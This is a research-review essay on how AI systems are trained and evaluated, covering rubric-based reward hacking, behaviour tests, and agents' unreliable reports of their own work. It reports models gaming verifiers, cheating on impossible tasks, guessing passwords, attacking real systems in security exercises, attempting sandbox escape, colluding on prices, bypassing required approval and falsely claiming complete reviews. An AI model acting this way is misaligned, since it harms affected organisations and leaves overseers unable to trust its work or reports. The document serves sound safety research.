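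Automated grading can be used for open-ended work if people check it. For each new model, the people who would normally accept or reject the work need to grade a random sample of what the grader passed, and the company needs to base its release decision on the share they accept. A sample of 100 pieces would give that share to within about ten percentage points either way, and costs far less than grading everything by hand. This works only if those people can recognise good work when they see it. If experts disagree about the work, or its results take years to arrive, the sample can't show whether a model is good enough to release.

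## Can training rewards be extended to work with no answer key?

A grader's mistakes distort scores in testing, but they matter more in training because the developer adjusts the model towards whatever the grader accepts. An answer key keeps such mistakes fairly rare in mathematics. For open-ended work, developers have begun to replace the answer key with a rubric and an AI model that applies it. This seems to help with writing, but on medical and scientific questions it has produced models whose answers score higher but are worse.

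### Training with an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. It writes several answers to the same question, a verifier scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model so that answers like the better ones become more likely. In mathematics the verifier can be a short program that gives 1 point if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares each score with those of the other answers to the same question:

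strength of the push = (answer's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.7 in training, compared with about 0.6 if six are correct. Rare successes on hard questions and rare mistakes by the verifier therefore change the model most.

Training on checkable tasks also improves open-ended work to some extent. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on everyday requests, using an AI judge to compare its replies with another model's. Its win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% on one test, AlpacaEval, and from 26.5% to 64.2% on another, Arena-Hard. They also trained the same starting model on 5,000 everyday requests, using a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. That version did better, winning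 61.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 79.4% on Arena-Hard. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from several subjects, did not close the gap and performed about as well as the one trained on mathematics.

Part of the gain from training on mathematics may have come from the model learning to respond to requests at all, because its developer had not yet trained it to follow instructions. The tests also measured which reply a judge preferred in a short exchange, which is different from measuring whether the model gives sound advice or can do a long job. Still, a developer that wants good open-ended work evidently has to reward that work more directly.

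*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. That makes the model's choice easy to check, but someone still has to decide which answer is best. Rubrics have become a more common solution.

### Scoring answers with a rubric

Each question gets its own list of weighted criteria. An AI verifier decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

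reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all criteria

A criterion can also describe something to avoid, in which case an answer earns the weight by avoiding it. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer tells the person to call an ambulance and not to drive to hospital (weight 5).
- It lists other warning signs (weight 3).
- It asks about existing heart conditions (weight 2).

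An answer that recommends an ambulance and lists warning signs, but doesn't mention driving, fully meets only the criterion with weight 3. Its reward should be 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. A lenient verifier that also gives full credit for the half-met criterion raises the reward to 0.8, so adding the advice about driving would not increase it further.

### Weak and strong verifiers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, measured how much a lenient verifier matters. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with rubrics. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the verifier. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded some of the answers by the same rubrics but did not influence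 the training. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields but costs much more to run.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the last check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these that all three panel models rejected:

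exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

| Field | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Under the weak verifier, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The training score also diverged from results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model kept nearly all of its gain. The exploitation rate under the weak verifier rose by about as much in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the model with 7 billion.

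The 65% rate is the false share of the model's new credits, not of all its points, and it can rise because real improvement slows down. If a model gains 61 real and 39 false credits in one period, then 21 real and 39 false ones in a later period, the rate goes from 39% to 65% although the number of new false credits stays the same. Whatever the cause of the rise, most of the new credits the weak verifier gave late in training did not reflect real progress.

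The panel can be wrong too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a measure of agreement that runs to 100, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak verifier about 75. The two verifiers differed by about five points on these ordinary answers, but training with one went very differently from training with the other. A developer that tested the weak verifier against experts before training could easily have thought it good enough.

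The researchers also sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake, using AI models to do the sorting:

- In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as in the ambulance example.
- In 35% the verifier credited something that the answer never stated, because it could be inferred or seemed plausible.
- In 29% the verifier matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or an answer on the right topic that lacked the required claim.

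The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Using a better verifier therefore reduces the number of false credits but doesn't eliminate any type.

### Judges with a bias

A verifier may also favor features that have nothing to do with the rubric, such as a confident tone. Real verifiers have many such biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one led a model to learn a given behavior. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. In each case, they added half a point to an answer's score if it contained one chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout.

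In six of eight training runs, the model learned to exploit the bias. On health questions, it learned to add blessings after about 68 steps and self-praise after about 460. The model found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature too. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Rewarding self-praise might also encourage agents to overclaim by reporting work they did not do.

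Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to identify when exploitation begins. It found the shift in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. The result is promising, but each run had a single planted bias with a large bonus of half a point, so weaker or mixed biases may be harder to spot.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a verifier that applies the rubric perfectly cannot reward a quality that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the strong verifier. They had the three panel models compare its answers with those of the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

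| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. It is much easier to list what a good medical answer should contain than all the ways an answer can mislead.

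The judges' instructions may account for part of the result. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, which favors the original model, but most people with a medical question would presumably have the same preference. The size of the effect also depends on the questions, and on HealthBench the overall rating fell by only about a quarter of a point. A better verifier still helps. One judge's ratings fell by 2.3 points after medical training with the weak verifier and by about 1 point with the strong one.

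*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal with a different model and attributed it to the reward adding up the criteria, which lets a model miss the one decision that matters and earn the points back with easy additions. After training, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for that case. Across the medical test, the rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

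The researchers then changed the reward in several ways and repeated the training:

| Medical training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Usual sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Usual sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 |
| One group for the whole rubric | 36.9 |

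Grouping recovers about a third of the loss, so the sum seems to be part of the problem but is unlikely to be all of it. When the whole rubric was a single group, the model couldn't make up for missing one criterion by meeting another, yet it still scored far below the untrained model. That fits the explanation that rubrics omit important faults, although the single group also gave the model little to learn from, because the answers in most batches all got the same score.

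Imitation worked better than any of these rewards on the physicians' criteria. When the researchers trained the model to copy a published set of example answers to medical questions, it scored 66.3, and its rubric score also rose. But its score on a multiple-choice medical exam fell by almost six points. Imitation also requires good examples, which a developer may not have for work that no current model does well.

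Under the usual sum, comparable scores rose by 16 points in writing but fell by 29 in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general conversation. Two AI judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not settle why writing improved, but the result fits the view of Bowkis and colleagues that writing is fuzzy yet easy to supervise.

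### How far the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to keep changing the rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a question so that their scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. GPT-4o-mini provided the training scores, and a stronger judge, which costs about twenty times as much, graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model they trained:

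| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Across three model sizes, it improved later scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Removing similar criteria together added another 1 to 3 points, because a near-copy of a missing criterion could no longer reward the same trick. Removing 60% of the criteria in medicine did worse than removing none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered what made an answer good. Almost all of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

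The best scores are nearly the same with and without dropout. A developer that used the full rubric and stopped at the best point would have had a better model than one that used dropout and trained past that point. Stopping at the right time therefore matters more than dropout, but developers can't tell when to stop from the training score, because it keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write answers. Then they calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

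gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to do without the rubric what it would do with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Going by the weak verifier's score, however, the researchers would have continued training to the end or very near it.

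Developers can use this signal to tell when a model has stopped improving on the rubric, but not whether the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop. Yet by then, judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Developers can also look for a verifier's weaknesses before training begins. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with AI judges as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept an empty answer, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers predicted which of 14 such patterns a model would exploit first by calculating its exposure:

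exposure = answers per training step × share that use the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

Each step had 256 answers, so a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about one, so the model should exploit the more common pattern first. In all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure, while the pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems, where a false success stands out from the other answers and is reinforced more strongly.

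Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns, because their model almost never produced them on its own. They could also measure the judges' mistakes exactly, since every problem had a known answer. For medical advice, a developer would need experts to work out how often the verifier is wrong, and could test only for tricks that somebody has thought of. Fixing a known weakness may not gain much time. When the researchers blocked the first pattern a model had exploited, another took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

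Other researchers try to improve the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Both address incomplete rubrics more directly than dropout does, but researchers still have to test a revised rubric against a judgement of the whole answer, or they will miss its remaining gaps.

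Reward-based training can be adapted to open-ended work by replacing the answer key with a rubric, provided that someone can tell without the rubric whether the model's answers are getting better. The developer needs to have experts blindly compare answers from successive stages of training with the original model's, and to stop training when the experts no longer prefer the newer answers. AI judges can do most of the comparisons if experts regularly check a sample. This approach fails on tasks that are hard to supervise, including much AI safety research, because the experts may prefer the same wrong answers that the rubric rewards.

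## Do short behaviour tests predict conduct on long jobs?

Rewards and grades mostly depend on what a model delivers. Companies also need to know how it did the work, because an agent can submit a correct report after reading files it was told not to open. Developers usually test for such misconduct before release by putting the model in short staged situations. Evidence from 2026 suggests that these tests are fairly good at comparing models on known kinds of misconduct, but much worse at predicting what an agent will do after many hours on a task it can't finish.

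### How a behaviour test works

A developer picks a forbidden act, writes a short episode in which the model could commit it, and runs the episode many times. For example, an agent might be told to speed up a program without editing the software tests. After twenty steps, a script checks whether the test files have changed. If they changed in 6 of 200 runs, the failure rate is 3%.

Before applying that figure to a long job, the developer has to assume that it named the right act in advance and that the temptation arises within twenty steps. It also has to assume that the agent treats the staged setting like real use. Length alone can make the figure misleading, even if the agent is equally likely to misbehave at every step:

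chance of at least one forbidden act = 1 − (1 − chance per step)^(number of steps)

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a given act at each step, the act will appear in 0.2% of twenty-step episodes but in 39% of 5,000-step jobs. Running 500 short episodes covers 10,000 steps and would still miss it about 37% of the time. A developer can solve that problem by running more episodes, unless the chance rises during the job. For instance, an agent might become more likely to commit the act after being stuck for ten hours, and no twenty-step episode starts from that state.

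Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report released with the model, describes a much larger version of the method. (Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards.) An investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. It plays the user, supplies tools and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Testers have less need to name the act in advance, because the investigator can come across behaviour they didn't expect.

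The absolute scores depend on which scenarios the audit includes, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. The company also lists blind spots, including very long runs, impossible tasks and agents working in teams, and notes that flaws in the simulated computers may let the model realize it is being tested.

### Tasks with no honest solution

An impossible coding task has tests that no legitimate solution can pass, so the agent can only admit failure or cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from the developers' system cards: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. These figures don't show which model is more honest, because they measure different behaviours.

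Instructions change the rates a good deal. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Task and instruction | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no extra instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, no extra instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
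| Computer use, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction lowered Opus 4.7's rate on coding from 45% to 12.5%. All the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. If so, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differed by only three attempts without the instruction, which may be chance. The rise for Opus 4.6 on computer use may also be chance.

Impossible tasks seem to raise the rate of attempted cheating, but by much less than comparing the 45% with rates of rewarded cheating on ordinary tasks would suggest. In one large group of coding environments used in training, cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, and in 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models, but these figures leave out attempts that earned no reward. On the environments that the most recent models shared, Anthropic flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of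 episodes, though this measurement defines an attempt differently from the one that produced the 45%.

Newer models still behave badly when they can't complete a task honestly. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen without providing a password. Every production Claude model it tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess or find credentials in every attempt. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the system more seriously.

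Anthropic traced this behaviour to its own training. Some tasks had mistakenly shown the model a login screen and rewarded it for bypassing the screen, and the behaviour spread to tasks without that flaw. The company later judged that around half of its computer-use training environments encouraged such hacks or made them possible, and it temporarily removed those environments from future training. The login test was a good one, but staff wrote it only after noticing the behaviour while reviewing training records by hand, and they could not have known what to test for much earlier.

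Bowkis and colleagues treat impossible tasks as the extreme of a trend in which such conduct gets worse as tasks get harder. Impossible tasks may differ from hard ones, though, because an agent can still succeed honestly at a hard task. In open-ended work, nobody may know whether the agent's task is hard or impossible. For example, a client can ask for a forecast that the available data cannot support, and neither the client nor the agent's developer will have labelled the request impossible.

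### A simulated year in business

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of $8,017 for Opus 4.6, 46% more than the previous best of $5,478. While running the business, the model colluded on prices, deceived others and made false claims.

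The score counts money however the agent obtained it. A company that looked only at the balance would have seen a better business agent, and the result doesn't show how much of the extra $2,539 came from collusion. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in another business evaluation, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. If a short test had asked the model for its opinion of price-fixing, it would have given a reassuring answer.

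These runs are better evidence that such conduct can occur than of how often it would occur. The other businesses and customers were simulated, and an agent that recognises the simulation may act more ruthlessly than it would with real money.

### Security exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic has also had incidents outside simulations. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

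In July, Anthropic had explained that the models seemed to believe the real internet was part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers restarted the runs from chosen points and edited the evidence in front of the model. The models turned out to differ:

- Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers made it clearer that they were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
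- An internal research model spent a long time checking and concluded that it had reached a copy of the whole internet. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most of the restarted runs it carried on.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. Hints that nobody had authorized this made it much less likely to proceed.

Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

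In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions from the incident, without anything that came before. The fresh copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. A short test would therefore have made the model's judgement look better than it was during the run. However, the experiment removed both the history and the goal, so it doesn't show that the number of hours made the difference.

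Anthropic calls the two underlying faults recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It had reported milder forms of both before, but its audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

The usual alignment tests had also failed to separate two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it earned a reward on them only for accepting failure. The other, trained without these tasks, scored slightly worse on the tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In later tests for biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, the released model averaged about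 4.1, while a version trained with more of the impossible tasks averaged about 2.8.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of UK AISI's own security tests. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. With so few runs, the underlying rate in this kind of exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

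Behaviour as severe as that in Anthropic's four incidents appears to be very rare elsewhere. The company searched about 481 million transcripts from training and testing and found no other cases that severe. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack.

### How far one test predicts another

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of them. In one, the model faced a security exercise with no permitted solution. In another, it had software tasks that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the first and tried to get out in the second:

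| Model | Harmful action in security exercise | Attempted escape in software task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In both tests, a model can't succeed without crossing a boundary, yet the rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did serious harm in a third of the security exercises. With only eight models, chance could hide a moderate relationship. Still, a developer that had run only the software test would have misjudged how Mythos 5.1 behaves in the security exercises.

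The percentages are also unreliable. In the security exercise, an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Mythos 5's 82% is about four times the share of UK AISI's runs that went wrong, although the two figures measure different things.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's figures for this, which come from an investigator model that inspects the tested model's internal workings. Test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

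In the simulated security exercise, suspecting a test seems at least as likely to have made models behave worse as better. The more common worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test, which makes the results too reassuring. But in every run with severe harm, the model had concluded that the setting was in some way fake. Mythos 5 judged the whole environment fake in 76% of its runs with severe harm, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The model was right that the simulation was fake, so the test may overstate the danger. However, Mythos 5 drew the same conclusion in the real incident, where it was wrong. Developers can't correct for test awareness without knowing whether it makes behaviour better or worse.

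### When short tests did predict conduct

Some short tests have matched what models later did at work. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5, but less willing than Mythos 5, to act without required human approval. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use found the same kind of behaviour. In one case, the model needed explicit approval for a deletion and quoted the user as saying something they had never written. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5.1 got around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 in internal use, the same order as in the audit.

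The agreement is encouraging, though the two results are not independent. Some audit scenarios start from real internal sessions that had already gone wrong, and the investigator explores how a new model would continue them. Anthropic does this sparingly, because a test based on one incident can become too specific to it, and a new model might never have got into the situation that an older one created. Even so, tests built from records of use are more realistic, and they let the model start in the middle of a long job without spending hours getting there.

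Cheating in training may also be an early sign of worse conduct. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of another company's security incident. The variant attacked a simulated outside organisation in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models did so in any run. This suggests that tests for small-scale cheating can sometimes warn of worse conduct in a different setting, at least when the cheating is frequent.

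*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's alignment testing now covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, "though it still has limits". Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model up to then. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful software to public repositories. Most of these additions cover problems that had already appeared.

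### Length, difficulty or a missing check?

Most of the tasks that went wrong had a clear measure of success, so the difficulty of judging results in open-ended work does not explain all of these failures. Software tests pass or fail, a vending business has a bank balance, and an agent in a security exercise either finds the hidden data or doesn't. By the definition used here, each goal was easy to measure, but the score did not depend on how the agent pursued it.

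Task length does not explain all of these cases either. Agents cheated on impossible coding tasks and guessed passwords at login screens without first working for hours. In most of the cases, the agent could not reach its goal by permitted means. Vending-Bench is an exception, since an agent can make money there honestly. But the agent's goal is to earn as much as possible, so it always has something to gain by breaking a rule.

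The lack of a check may cause a different kind of failure. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. Since the model did well on difficult software work, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain those choices. However, this was only one research task, and METR reports bad judgement on it but doesn't mention broken rules.

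Blocked goals and scores that ignore the agent's methods probably cause much of the misconduct, and long jobs probably give it more chances to occur. A missing check makes it harder to notice. None of these tests varied the causes separately. A researcher could do so by giving agents jobs of the same length, making half of the jobs impossible, and letting only some of the agents run a program that checks their work. Anthropic plans tests that last thousands of turns, but these will reveal little about the effect of length unless some of the tasks are solvable.

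Developers can adapt short behaviour tests to long jobs, but they need to include tasks with no permitted solution, start some tests from the middle of real jobs, and compare the results with what monitoring finds after release. Whether this works depends on whether the developer has records of long jobs similar to the ones it plans to give the agent. Without those records, a clean result shows only that the model avoided the acts testers thought to check for, in the situations they set up.

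## Can an agent's account of its own work be trusted?

Testers can review everything an agent did, but most users read only the report it writes at the end. On a measurable task this matters less, because a user who doubts the report can run the program and see whether it works. On an open-ended task there is often nothing to run. When an agent audits a billing service and reports no serious problems, its report reads the same whether it opened every file or a tenth of them. The user relies on that report to decide whether to look further, and so does any agent that later takes over the job.

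Two studies from late 2026 found that agents' reports on their own work are often wrong about what the agents did. Both studies compared the reports with logs of the agents' actions, which is possible even when nobody can yet judge the result of the work.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The definition does not depend on whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or whether the work turned out well. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted a few defects in each set.

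| Scenario | Files | What the user wants to know | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | The main risks in a billing service | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | What to fix first in a company's server setup | 1 |
| Release check | 221 | Whether payments software is ready to release | 4 |
| Proof review | 240 | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 3 |
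| Sprint planning | 519 | What a software team should work on next | 3 |

Eight proprietary models ran in the software their developers sell with them, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The instructions didn't pressure the agents to cheat, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. The files were also short enough for each proprietary model to take in all at once. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

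To measure reading, the researchers identified the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools, whether the main agent or a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) had opened it. Seeing only the file's name did not count. This standard is lenient. For example, GPT-5.6-sol told the user it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the benchmark did not count that as overclaiming. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

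A program decided which reviews were incomplete. For those, a judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final message and brief, along with a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched. It then decided whether the agent had disclosed the unfinished work, failed to mention it, or claimed a complete review. The judge never saw the full record, so it only compared the agent's wording with the list.

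| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full.

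The judge's answers were consistent, though they could still be wrong. When the researchers had it judge every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same answer all eight times in 91% of cases, and most of the disagreement was over whether an agent had made a false claim or only kept quiet. Some of the silent cases are debatable. In one, Gemini opened 24 of 519 files and reported that it had evaluated the backlog by filtering for deadlines and priorities, which some readers would consider a fair description of a shortcut. A firmer figure is the 52.8% of incomplete reviews that came with an explicit false claim.

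Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, mostly because of the files they had not read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But when an agent admits a gap, the user has a reason to check the remaining files, which a false claim would have removed. Claude Opus 5 once reported reading all 221 files of the payments software, "not a sample", when it had not opened 46 of them, including the one that contained the defect it missed.

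Agents can read more if they divide the work. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600 runs in each condition. Among those incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Some of the remaining misleading reports may have been honest mistakes by a main agent that did not know a subagent had skipped files.

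The researchers designed the scenarios mostly by trying them on Claude Opus and found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. These rates therefore apply to long, demanding reviews and would probably be lower for shorter jobs.

### False claims in everyday programming

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports that agents had written for real users. Their data came from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, some claims fitting more than one:

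| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports that all changes to a web page are in place, but some of the page's controls are unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counts 14 pending tasks when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents one possible cause of a silent audio player as established |
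| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a new version as healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

The categories divide into eleven subtypes. The most common, with 110 claims, was calling work complete when a required part was missing. In another 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour that failed under some condition the promise covered. In 56, it treated an intermediate step, such as a passing test, as proof that the whole feature worked.

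In one case of unfinished work, an agent was updating a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review and accept. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user then noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. After another upload that changed nothing, the agent found that it had been sending the work to the main project, while the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy. Neither the passing tests nor the successful upload would have revealed this mistake, but anyone could have found it by comparing the upload's destination with the one the pull request was tracking.

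Each of these cases began with a user noticing something, so they cannot show how common false claims are. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports, each from a different conversation. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. The 37% is close to the 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs in which the agent falsely claimed a complete review, but only by coincidence, because a single wrong number was enough for a report to count in this sample. The developers had chosen to share their logs, so they may not be typical.

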